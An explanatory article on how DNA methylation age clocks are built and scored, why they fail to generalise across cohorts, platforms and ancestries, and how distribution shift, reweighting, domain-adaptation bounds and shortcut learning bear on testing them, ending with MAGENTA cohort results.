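# Generalisation of machine-learning models beyond their training population and platform, and how to test it

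## What is an age clock, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

An age clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's age, or rate of ageing, from biological measurements. Most use DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags (methyl groups) to DNA. Cells add and remove these tags throughout life, and at many places in the genome the share of tagged copies rises or falls with age in much the same way across people. A laboratory can therefore estimate a stranger's age from a blood sample, often to within a few years.

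Outside forensic work, researchers rarely want a person's clock age for its own sake, because they could ask the person's age. They want the age gap, which is clock age minus calendar age, often adjusted for calendar age. Many papers call it age acceleration. A 50-year-old with a clock age of 57 has an age gap of seven years, and researchers hope this gap reflects a body ageing faster than usual. It may instead arise because the sample was processed in a different laboratory or on a different chip, or because the person comes from a population unlike the one used to build the clock. A clock generalises if it stays accurate on kinds of people and samples that its builders did not use.

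### From a blood sample to an estimated age

Methyl groups sit mostly at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C comes directly before a G. On any single copy of the DNA, a site either has a methyl group or doesn't. A blood sample contains many cells, so the laboratory measures the CpG methylation level, which is the share of DNA copies, from 0 to 1, that carry a methyl group at that site.

The usual instrument is a methylation array, a chip covered with short DNA probes. Hannum, Guinney and colleagues, in *Genome-wide Methylation Profiles Reveal Quantitative Views of Human Aging Rates*, used an Illumina chip that covers 485,577 sites. The laboratory first treats the DNA with bisulfite, which converts unmethylated Cs and leaves methylated ones unchanged, so a difference in methylation becomes a difference in sequence. For each site, one probe binds the methylated version and another binds the unmethylated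 version. The methylation level is the brightness of the methylated probe divided by the combined brightness of both. For example, if the methylated probe reads 3,000 units and the unmethylated probe reads 1,000, the level is 0.75.

A typical clock turns these levels into an age by a weighted sum:

clock age = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is the methylation level at one site and each β is a weight. If a site's weight is positive, higher methylation there raises the predicted age.

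The difficulty lies in choosing the weights. Hannum and colleagues had 482 people to learn from and nearly half a million sites. With far more weights than people, ordinary regression can match every known age exactly, in infinitely many ways, mostly by fitting noise. Both Hannum's group and Steve Horvath, who built the other well-known clock of 2013, used a method called the elastic net, through the software package glmnet. It looks for the weights that minimise

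(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ [ ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ βⱼ² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ| ]

where yᵢ is the calendar age of person i and N is the number of people. The part before λ is half the average squared error. The bracket is a penalty on large weights, and it has two ingredients. The sum of squares, known as the ridge penalty, shrinks weights towards zero and pulls the weights of correlated sites towards each other, but it keeps every site in the model. The sum of absolute values, the lasso penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero; from a group of correlated sites it tends to keep one and discard the others. The number α sets the mixture. At 0.5, Horvath's choice, the method tends to keep or drop a correlated group as a whole.

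The analyst chooses the strength of the penalty, λ, by cross-validation. The software splits the people into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until it has predicted every part. The analyst then usually takes the λ with the smallest average error, or a slightly larger one.

This objective depends only on the data at hand, not on any person, tissue or machine outside them. A site gets a weight if it helps to predict age in those data, which may be because of biology or because the older participants' samples happened to be processed in a different week. Variation caused by such differences in processing is called a batch effect. Hannum's group added batch to their model as a separate term but still could not test whether ethnicity affected the rate of ageing, because ethnicity and batch were correlated in their data.

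Their final clock uses 71 sites measured in whole blood from people aged 19 to 101. *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types* (Horvath, 2013) combined 82 public datasets covering 51 tissues and cell types. The elastic net kept 353 of 21,369 candidate sites. The model predicts a transformed age, logarithmic up to adulthood and linear afterwards, because methylation changes fastest in childhood.

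The age signal at any one site is weak. The typical methylation level at Horvath's 353 sites differed by an average of only 0.032 between people under 35 and people over 55. If an instrument reads a site 0.03 too high, the error is about as large as that difference, although errors across many sites partly cancel if some are too high and others too low.

### Training, testing and what separates them

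Training data are the samples that builders use to set a model's weights. Test data are samples they hold out of training to check how the finished model performs on new cases. A cohort is a group of people recruited and measured together in one study. Tissue means the part of the body a sample comes from, such as blood, saliva or muscle. A platform is the instrument or assay, including its version, that turns a sample into numbers. Illumina's 27K, 450K and EPIC chips are three platforms, and DNA sequencing is another.

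Test data can differ from the training data in any of these respects, or in none. Hannum and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.96 between clock age and calendar age in their 482 training people, with an error of 3.9 years. In a second cohort of 174 people, the correlation was 0.91 and the error 4.9 years. But the same team had processed both sets of samples in the same way, so the test could not show how much error a new laboratory would add. Horvath trained on 39 datasets and tested on 32 others, drawn from many research groups and tissues. The correlation was 0.97 in the training data and 0.96 in the test data, and the error rose from 2.9 to 3.6 years. This was a harder test, though Horvath made it somewhat easier by selecting the training sets partly so that their average age, 43, would be close to that of the test data.

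### What clocks learn to predict

The clocks of 2013 were trained to predict calendar age, and researchers now call such clocks first generation. Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan*, argued that training on calendar age discards useful information. A site that separates healthy 60-year-olds from ill ones may change little with time, and would then be of no use for predicting calendar age.

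Second-generation clocks are therefore built to predict health or mortality. Levine's group first modelled the risk of death among 9,926 American adults to derive a "phenotypic age", computed from calendar age and nine routine blood tests, including albumin, glucose and white cell count. This is itself an age clock that needs no DNA. In a later sample it correlated with calendar age at 0.94, largely because calendar age is one of its inputs. The group then used an elastic net to predict phenotypic age from methylation in 456 people in Italy. The resulting clock, PhenoAge, is a weighted sum of methylation at 513 sites. Its correlation with calendar age in five other samples ranged from 0.62 to 0.89.

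*DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan* (Lu, Quach and colleagues, 2019) describes a clock designed to predict time to death. GrimAge combines methylation-based estimates of seven blood proteins and of past smoking with the person's calendar age and sex. The result is a risk score with no natural unit, so the team converted it to years by rescaling it to match the mean and variance of calendar age in the training data. Those data came from a group in the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts whose average age was 66, and a GrimAge "year" is defined relative to that group.

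Third-generation clocks estimate the pace of change. *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging* (Belsky, Caspi and colleagues, 2022) describes one built from a study of 1,037 babies born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973. The study measured 19 indicators of organ function at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. Belsky's group estimated each person's rate of change on every indicator, added the rates up and scaled the total to an average of 1. They then trained an elastic net to predict that pace from methylation at age 45, using 173 sites. A result of 1.2 means 1.2 years of biological change per calendar year. A clock's training target is more useful to know than its generation, which sources can label differently. Roberts, in *Epigenetic Clocks Power Biological Age Data*, puts DunedinPACE in the third generation, while Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape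 of Clinical Aging Clocks*, list it under the second.

Clocks built from other molecules involve the same choice of target. *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases* (Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a clock for calendar age built from 204 blood proteins measured in the UK Biobank, a large British cohort. The model adds up many small decision trees, whereas the methylation clocks use a weighted sum. Its predictions correlated with calendar age at 0.94 in British participants held out of training. *Proteomic aging clock (PAC) predicts age‐related outcomes in middle‐aged and older adults* describes a clock from the same biobank and protein assay that targets mortality, and its correlation with calendar age is 0.77. The lower correlation does not show that the second clock is worse. Any distance from calendar age is an error for a clock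 that targets calendar age, but for one that targets mortality, the distance mixes error with the signal the clock was built to capture. Separating the two would require knowing a person's true biological age, which nobody can observe.

### Measuring the error

Clocks that predict calendar age are simpler to score, though one number is never enough. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. Horvath's 3.6 years is the median absolute error, which means that half the samples had errors smaller than 3.6 years, and the figure would be the same however large the worst errors were.

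Pearson's correlation, r, is the covariance of clock age and calendar age divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed values across the range of predictions, is about the particular line. The analyst fits calendar age = a + b × clock age, where a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated clock has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are bunched too closely together, and a slope below 1 that they are too spread out. (Clock papers often fit the line the other way round, with clock age as the outcome, and the two slopes are not interchangeable.)

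Five invented people and three invented clocks show how far these measures can part company.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | r | MAE | RMSE | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar age | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | | | | | |
| Clock A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Clock B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 1.00 | 6 | 7.1 | −50 | 2 |
| Clock C | 33 | 38 | 52 | 57 | 70 | 0.99 | 2 | 2.3 | −2.5 | 1.05 |

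Clock A has a perfect correlation but is wrong by ten years for everyone. Clock B also has a perfect correlation, and its average error is zero, but it estimates Ana's age ten years too high and Eva's ten years too low. Clock C has the lowest correlation but is the only one worth using without correction. Real clocks can behave like Clock A. In skin fibroblasts, Horvath found a correlation of 0.92 but a median error of 12 years, even though those samples were part of the training data.

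The usual adjustment of the age gap can conceal this kind of failure. Lu and colleagues fit a line that predicts clock age from calendar age, then take each person's distance above or below the line as the age gap. With this adjustment, all five people have an age gap of exactly zero on Clock A. This is harmless, even desirable, in a study comparing people within one cohort, because a shared offset cancels. But the adjustment doesn't help a customer who gets a single number from a testing company, or anyone comparing the unadjusted clock ages of two cohorts when only one has the offset.

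Another weakness of correlation is that it depends on how widely the ages in a dataset are spread. Horvath showed that datasets with a wider spread of ages tended to give higher correlations, and among newborns, who are all the same age, there is no correlation to compute. For example, the protein clock of Argentieri and colleagues had correlations of 0.94 in Britain, 0.92 in China and 0.94 in Finland, and the paper describes the accuracy as similar. But the standard deviation of age was 8.2 years in the British cohort, 12 in the Chinese and 15 in the Finnish, and the model explained 88, 82 and 87 per cent of the variance in age respectively. Multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of the unexplained share gives a typical error of roughly 2.8 years in Britain and nearly twice that in China (5.1) and Finland (5.4). Part of the increase may come from participants outside the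 training data's age range of 39 to 71.

### Accuracy in one place and in another

A clock of calendar age generalises if, with its weights kept fixed, it predicts age in new data with an error about as small as its builders reported, an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. A clock may generalise to some kinds of new data and not others, such as to people in another country but not to another tissue.

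The choice of model can hang on it too. Argentieri's group compared six machine-learning methods. The one they adopted came second on the held-out British participants and first on the Chinese and Finnish ones, so a team with only British data would have picked a different model. (It also means that the foreign data helped to choose the clock as well as to test it.)

More than a decade after the first widely used clocks, *DNA methylation and prediction of biological age* (Chen, Cheng and Ji, 2026) lists generalisability across tissues and populations among the field's major unsolved problems. According to Roberts, Horvath said at a conference the same year that the field still lacks reference standards and that different validated laboratories do not get the same readout. Whether accuracy measured in one place holds in another depends first on what has changed between the two places, which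 may be the people, the relation between their biology and their age, or only the measurements a machine gives for the same blood.

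## In what ways can new data differ from the training data?

An invented clock that reads a single CpG site is enough to show most of the ways in which a model can fail on new data. Suppose that a person's methylation level at this site is

x = 0.20 + 0.005 × age + noise

where the noise differs from person to person with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.04. A typical 50-year-old has a level of 0.45, and a typical 60-year-old 0.50. The builders train on people whose ages have a mean of 50 and an SD of 15, and both the ages and the noise follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Least-squares regression of age on methylation then gives

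clock age = 50 + 155.7 × (x − 0.45)

The weight of 155.7 years is the covariance of age and methylation (0.005 × 15² = 1.125) divided by the variance of methylation (0.075² + 0.04² = 0.007225). The correlation between clock age and calendar age is 0.88, and the RMSE is 7.1 years. Real clocks with hundreds of sites are much more accurate, but their errors on new data arise in the same ways, and the arithmetic in this example is exact.

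### Which part of the distribution changes

Statisticians describe a dataset by its joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input x and outcome y. For the clock, x is methylation and y is age. There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) describes how common each methylation level is, and P(y) describes how common each age is. P(y | x) is the spread of ages among people with a given level, which the clock is meant to predict. P(x | y) is the spread of levels among people of a given age, which more closely reflects the biology.

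Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in training and in use. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used several names for the same kind of shift and the same name for incompatible kinds. They proposed defining each kind by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

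In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. This would happen to the clock if a biobank picked samples by their reading at the site, without regard to age. The chosen readings might average an unusually high 0.58, with an SD of 0.05, but people with any given reading would still be as old, on average, as the clock predicts. Covariate shift is more natural when the inputs come before the outcome. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. A clock that predicts mortality may undergo a similar shift when researchers use it in a town with more smokers.

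In prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the new cohort has a mean age of 76 and an SD of 6, with the same biology as before. The average reading is again 0.58, so the average clock age is 70.2, 5.8 years too low. The correlation falls to 0.60.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome differs. Suppose that in another population the site gains 0.004 a year instead of 0.005. The clock would be about right for 30-year-olds, but it would underestimate the age of 50-year-olds by 8 years and of 70-year-olds by 15.

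In measurement shift, the same biological state yields different numbers. If a new platform reads the site 0.02 too high, the clock adds 155.7 × 0.02 = 3.1 years to everyone's result, and the correlation doesn't change. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, write this as x = m(L), where L is a hidden state and m is a mapping that depends on the environment. The new platform changes m but not L, so a correction only has to recover the old readings, whereas after a concept shift the model has to learn something new.

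| New data | What changes | Average error (years) | RMSE (years) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | Nothing | 0 | 7.1 | 0.88 |
| People picked for high readings | P(x) | 0 | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| Older cohort | P(y) | −5.8 | 8.6 | 0.60 |
| Site gains 0.004 a year | P(x given y) | −7.8 | 11.5 | 0.83 |
| Platform reads 0.02 too high | The recording of x | +3.1 | 7.7 | 0.88 |

The correlation is also misleading here. The errors are largest in the population in which the site changes more slowly, yet the correlation is higher there than among the people picked for high readings, whose clock ages are as accurate as ever.

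Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and prior shift to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs. Ageing changes methylation, but methylation doesn't change calendar age, so a clock that predicts calendar age can be subject to prior shift. In their definition of concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes while the distribution of the cause stays fixed. They describe problems in which both change as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They wrote this in 2012 about classification in general, but both can change for a methylation clock too, because a new cohort is often older than the training cohort and from a different laboratory.

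Terms for a change of scanner still vary. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes it as covariate shift, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) gives it the separate name acquisition shift, and Storkey calls it domain shift. Covariate shift would be the wrong label for the one-site clock. On the new platform, people with a reading of 0.45 have a true level of 0.43 and an average age of 47 instead of 50. P(y | x) has therefore changed, and a method that assumes it is unchanged will not correct the error.

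Different kinds of shift can produce the same data, even when every age is known. A population whose methylation at the site really is 0.02 higher at every age gives the same readings as the faulty platform. So does a cohort whose blood contains ten percentage points more of a cell type in which the site's methylation is 0.20 higher. Storkey calls a change in the mixture of sources "source component shift". In all three cases the clock is 3.1 years too high, and nobody can identify the cause from the recorded ages and readings alone. A laboratory would have to run the same blood on both platforms or count the cells.

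### Why old people look young and young people look old

The older cohort's biology matched the training cohort's, and yet the clock was almost six years out. The cause is regression to the mean. For a person of a given age, the average clock age is

50 + 0.78 × (age − 50)

because each year adds 0.005 to methylation and the clock multiplies this by 155.7. A 20-year-old gets 26.6 on average, which is 6.6 years too high, and an 80-year-old gets 73.4, which is 6.6 years too low.

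Least squares pulls its age estimates towards the middle even when the fitting is done correctly, because a high reading can come from an old person or from a younger one with positive noise, and the training cohort has far more people of 60 than of 90. The builders could instead invert the biological line and use age = (x − 0.20) / 0.005, which is right on average at every age. But this formula doesn't shrink the noise, so the RMSE in the training cohort would rise from 7.1 to 8.0 years.

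Pulling predictions towards 50 reduces error only among people whose ages are spread like those in training. In the older cohort it increases error, and the calibration slope falls from 1 in training to 0.46. Guessing 76 for everyone in that cohort would give an RMSE of 6 years, compared with the clock's 8.6. Refitting the clock to that cohort would give a predicted age of 76 + 72 × (x − 0.58) and an RMSE of 4.8 years.

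Real clocks show the same pattern. *Systematic underestimation of the epigenetic clock and age acceleration in older subjects* (El Khoury, Gorrie-Stone and colleagues, 2019) applied Horvath's clock to several brain regions and to blood from 1,175 people in a British household survey. Clock age rose by clearly less than one year per calendar year, and the shortfall grew with age. Hannum's clock gave similar results on the blood samples. In a study of dolphins, *Dental Ageing Offers New Insights Into the First Epigenetic Clock*, all three models overestimated the ages of young animals and underestimated those of old ones.

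The extreme case is in *Centenarian clocks* (Dec, Clement and colleagues, 2023), whose data included 184 people aged 100 or more, with an average age of 105.6. The median error for centenarians was 12 years with Horvath's clock, 18 with Hannum's and 15 with a later clock for skin and blood, and all three clocks underestimated age. Dec and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, but a rough check suggests that this explains only part of the error. In a plain regression, the slope of clock age on calendar age is the square of the correlation. Horvath's clock has a correlation of 0.96, which gives a slope of 0.92. With an average training age of 43, the clock should then underestimate the age of someone of 105.6 by about 5 years, while the median error was 12. The elastic net's penalty pulls estimates somewhat further towards the mean. El Khoury and colleagues propose another cause,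 saturation, in which a site that is already almost fully methylated or unmethylated can change little further. Of the ten most influential sites in Horvath's clock, they found three that might be saturated in the cerebellum of elderly people. If saturation contributes to the error, the relation between methylation and age bends in late life, and a linear clock would be wrong there even with plenty of centenarians in its training data.

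Regression to the mean also affects the unadjusted age gap. On the one-site clock, the gap correlates with calendar age at −0.47 in the training cohort itself. *Exploring the Relationship of Relative Telomere Length and the Epigenetic Clock* reports a correlation of −0.75 in 773 people whose ages researchers estimated with a seven-site clock. Anything else that changes with age will then appear related to the age gap. For example, El Khoury and colleagues found that the age gap in the cerebellum was associated with how far Alzheimer's disease had spread through the brain (P = 0.002), but the association disappeared when they added calendar age to the model (P = 0.79). They recommend including age in every such analysis.

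The older cohort's low correlation has a separate cause, range restriction. For the one-site clock,

r = 0.005 × SD / √[(0.005 × SD)² + 0.04²]

where SD is the spread of ages in the cohort. Nothing in the formula refers to the mean age. A cohort of 50-year-olds with an SD of 6 would also have a correlation of 0.60, although the clock would be right about them on average. Dec and colleagues found correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for the three older clocks across ages 40 to 115, and of 0.69 to 0.80 among people of 80 and over. Those lower figures are partly an effect of the narrower range, so they can't by themselves establish that the clocks are worse at ranking the very old.

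### Reweighting the training data

If the shift is a pure covariate shift, the builders can estimate the clock's error in a new population without knowing anyone's age there. Let ℓ be the loss, such as the squared error, and f the model. Then

E_new[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_train[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x)

To prove it, we write the left side as a sum of ℓ(f(x), y) P(y | x) P_new(x) over all x and y, then multiply and divide each term by P_train(x). Each person in the training data is then weighted by how common their reading is in the new population relative to the training population, which statisticians call importance weighting. The builders can use the same weights to refit the model.

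For the people picked for high readings, a training person with a reading of 0.60 would get a weight of about 7, and one with a reading of 0.45 a weight of about 1/17. The estimate would then depend mostly on a small part of the training data. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², a thousand weighted training people would be equivalent to about 184 unweighted ones. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues note in their preface that the weights remove bias in large samples but increase variance.

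Refitting with weights may also be unnecessary. Storkey argues that covariate shift makes no difference to a model that already has P(y | x) right everywhere. The one-site clock is such a model, so reweighting would only make its two coefficients noisier. Weights help when the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation. The weighted line then fits well where the new readings lie and badly elsewhere, which doesn't matter because the model won't be used there.

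The identity fails if a reading x occurs in the new population but P_train(x) is zero, because the weight would require division by zero. The new readings must therefore lie within the range of the training readings. If the site reads between 0.2 and 0.8 in all the training blood but 0.95 in some other tissue, no training sample can be reweighted to represent that reading. The clock will still extrapolate its line and return an age, 128 years in this case. A smaller gap produces a more plausible age that may be just as unfounded. *Designing Epigenetic Clocks for Wildlife Research* warns that a clock trained on a narrow range of ages becomes biased outside it, partly because methylation changes faster at some stages of life than at others.

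A failure is harder to notice when P(y | x) has changed, because the weights look reasonable. The readings follow the same distribution in the older cohort and in the group picked for high readings (mean 0.58, SD 0.05), but the average age is 76 in the older cohort and 70 in the other group. Weights computed from readings alone must therefore give the same answer for both groups, which is wrong for the older cohort.

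*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that the two assumptions tend to lead to conspicuously different estimates, and recommends assuming prior shift if the outcome causes the inputs. For calendar-age clocks, assuming prior shift means weighting each training person by P_new(y) / P_train(y), the frequency of their age in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data. Researchers testing a clock usually know the ages in the new cohort, so they needn't guess which kind of shift has occurred.

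### From one site to many

With many sites, the errors add up. If the average reading at site j shifts by δⱼ for people of the same age, and the clock's weight there is βⱼ, the clock's average error changes by

bias = β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂ + … + βₚδₚ

This holds exactly for any clock that is a weighted sum, whatever caused the shifts. The bias depends on how the shifts line up with the weights. In a clock with 100 sites, half with a weight of +10 years and half with −10, a shift of 0.02 at every site changes the predicted age by 0.2 years per site. If every site is measured too high, the positive and negative weights cancel and the bias is zero. If the direction of the shift is random from site to site, the bias is typically about 2 years. If the sites with positive weights are measured too high and those with negative weights too low, the bias is 20 years.

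A platform's average error per site is therefore a poor guide to how the platform will affect a given clock. The weights also differ enormously in size. In Horvath's clock they range from 0.0000059 to 3.07 on the clock's transformed age scale, according to El Khoury and colleagues, so a shift at a few sites can outweigh shifts at all the rest.

### Can theory put a limit on the damage?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can do on new data. Their theorem covers models that answer a yes-or-no question, so let the one-site clock decide only whether a person is over 50. With S for the source (the training population) and T for the target (the new one), the bound is

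ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε(h) is the share of people that the rule h classifies wrongly. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on disagreements between rules in the family from which the builders chose h. Any two rules in the family disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the family could achieve.

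To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus ½ d(S, T). They can disagree in the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

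The bound implies that a model should transfer if it does well in training, the new inputs resemble the old ones, and some single rule works in both places. However, its numerical value is rarely useful. For the older cohort, if the family consists of all rules of the form "over 50 if the reading exceeds some threshold" and the clock's threshold is 0.45, the source error is 0.16, half the divergence is 0.68 and λ is about 0.16. These add up to 1.0, so the bound doesn't rule out the clock misclassifying everyone. The true error rate is about 0.005, because nearly everybody in the cohort is over 50 and has a reading well above 0.45. The bound is much higher because it has to cover the worst case consistent with those three values, and this cohort is far from that case.

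In practice the ingredients are also hard to get. Nobody can compute λ without outcomes from the target, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Finding the pair of rules with the greatest difference is computationally intractable for most families. The version of the theorem for finite samples adds a further term,

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

where m is the number of people sampled from each population, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v, the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the family. For a weighted sum of 353 sites with a cut-off, v is 354. With a thousand people from each population and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 9.3, although no error rate can exceed 1. To bring it down to 0.05 would take about 86 million people from each. And a clock estimates a number, so its builders need a different theorem, such as those in *Domain Adaptation*,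 which uses another measure of distance to cover other kinds of loss.

Ben-David and colleagues show that researchers can approximate a divergence of this type in practice by training a classifier to tell source samples from target samples. The inputs differ if the classifier separates the samples easily. If it fails, that family of classifiers cannot distinguish the inputs, but the relation between inputs and outcome may still have changed, and such a change affects the bound only through λ.

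### Models that pass the internal test for the wrong reason

Suppose now that the one-site clock uses a site with no connection to ageing, instead of one that changes with age. The laboratory processed everyone under 50 in one week and everyone over 50 in the next, and measurements at that site were higher in the second week. The site therefore separates a group with an average age of 38 from one with an average age of 62. The clock would have a correlation of 0.80 with calendar age, both in the training data and in any random sample that the builders held out. In a new laboratory that processed everyone together, it would give everyone about the same age.

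*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the original pictures equally well. Testing on more pictures of the same kind can't show which of these rules a network has learned, however many pictures the test includes. Some hospital models have similarly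 relied on marks on X-rays that identify the hospital.

A larger training set helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the outcome. For example, adding ten thousand more people processed in the same two weeks would make the one-site clock rely more heavily on the wrong site.

In the laboratory example, using the useless site improves predictions on data like the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Often many models do equally well on held-out data from the training population, and the choice among them depends on details that nobody thought important, such as the random number that starts the fitting. In one of their examples, a simulated epidemic, the early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission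 rate minus the recovery rate. Many pairs of rates give the same growth and fit the early data identically, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude. The model had exactly the right form in this simulation, so the failure came entirely from the early data not determining both rates.

D'Amour and colleagues' test on real genetic data is closer to age clocks, because the models were also weighted sums of measurements at many places in the genome. The models predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants in the UK Biobank. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so analysts usually group them and keep one from each group. The team built 1,000 models that differed in which variant they kept from each group. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed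 as non-British. A model's rank among the British participants barely predicted its rank among the others (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the rest.

Clock builders face the same choice whenever a penalty keeps one of several correlated CpG sites. A second site might track the first so closely in the training cohort that a clock could use either with the same results. If a new platform reads the first site correctly but the second 0.02 too high, a clock that uses the first is unaffected, one that uses the second is off by 3.1 years, and one that splits its weight equally between them is off by 1.6 years. Before anyone used the new platform, no test on the training cohort could have favoured one of the three clocks.

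## Why are age clocks less accurate in some populations?

Two CpG sites that look interchangeable in the training cohort may not be interchangeable in a new population or on a new platform. For example, a genetic variant that raises methylation at one of them may be rare in the training cohort but common elsewhere. Users often cannot tell how much this affects a clock, because most clock studies don't report their participants' ancestry or even their country. Cruz-Gonzalez, Okpala and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Methylation clocks fail to generalize across genetically admixed individuals*, and then test several clocks on admixed people, meaning those with recent ancestors from more than one continent.

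### The MAGENTA cohorts

MAGENTA is a study of late-onset Alzheimer's disease in the Americas, with 313 patients and 308 people without dementia. The participants, whose average age was 76, were 205 African Americans, 158 Puerto Ricans, 133 White Americans, 82 Peruvians and 43 Cubans. The researchers measured methylation in blood with the second version of Illumina's EPIC chip. They randomly assigned samples to plates and chips so that ancestry, age and sex would not be correlated with batch. They estimated the shares of African, European and Indigenous American ancestry from each person's genome.

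Their main test applied Horvath's clock to the controls. The RMSE here is the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Controls | People | Median African ancestry | r | Median absolute error (years) | RMSE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65 | – | 0.72 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| African American | 107 | 85% | 0.51 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Puerto Rican | 74 | 15% | 0.45 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Cuban | 21 | 6% | 0.68 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
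| Peruvian | 41 | 2% | 0.72 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The correlation was lower in African Americans (P = 0.016) and Puerto Ricans (P = 0.007) than in the White cohort. These P values match a one-sided test for a lower correlation. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.03 and 0.015. The Cuban cohort is too small to show whether its correlation is also lower, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.86.

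The gap between the cohorts is smaller when measured by error than by correlation. The typical Puerto Rican control had an error only about a month larger than the typical White control. If both cohorts had the same spread of ages and the same slope of clock age on calendar age, a fall in correlation from 0.72 to 0.45 would require the scatter around the line to double, but the RMSE rose by only 12 per cent. Either a constant offset makes up much of the White cohort's error, or part of the fall comes from a flatter slope, a narrower range of ages or chance. The team reports that the age distributions were similar, with median ages between 73 and 79.

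In the reviews published by eLife, one reviewer objected that the first version of the paper compared whole cohorts when it could have analysed each person's ancestry. Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues then regressed the clock's error on each person's share of African ancestry, adjusting for calendar age, and estimated 1.46 years more error for someone with entirely African ancestry than for someone with none (P = 0.039). This helps explain the clock's lower accuracy in the African American cohort, but hardly explains it in the Puerto Rican one. Puerto Ricans had the lowest correlation of all, yet at their median of 15 per cent African ancestry, the regression predicts only 0.2 years of extra error. However, the top quarter of Puerto Ricans had over 25 per cent African ancestry, and several people had over 50 per cent.

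Other clocks showed the same pattern as Horvath's. Hannum's clock and a later one from Zhang and colleagues, which had far more training data, both correlated better with age across the cohorts, at 0.74 and 0.88 in the White controls. But both still had their lowest correlations in African Americans and Puerto Ricans. So did PhenoAge, although the gap was smaller. Versions of the clocks based on principal components did not remove the difference, and neither did averaging five clocks.

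### Does the difference hold in other studies?

The team repeated the analysis on three existing blood datasets: two of African Americans, from the GENOA study and the Grady Trauma Project, and one of White people in northern Sweden.

| | People aged 55+ | Their median age | r, 55+ | Median error, 55+ | r, all ages | Median error, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 280 | 70 | 0.79 | 3.7 | 0.97 | 3.0 |
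| GENOA | 865 | 62.7 | 0.67 | 4.1 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| Grady | 62 | 58 | 0.57 | 5.5 | 0.88 | 5.1 |

(For Grady participants aged 55 and over, a figure caption gives a correlation of 0.49, but the main text and the appendix by Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues both give 0.57.)

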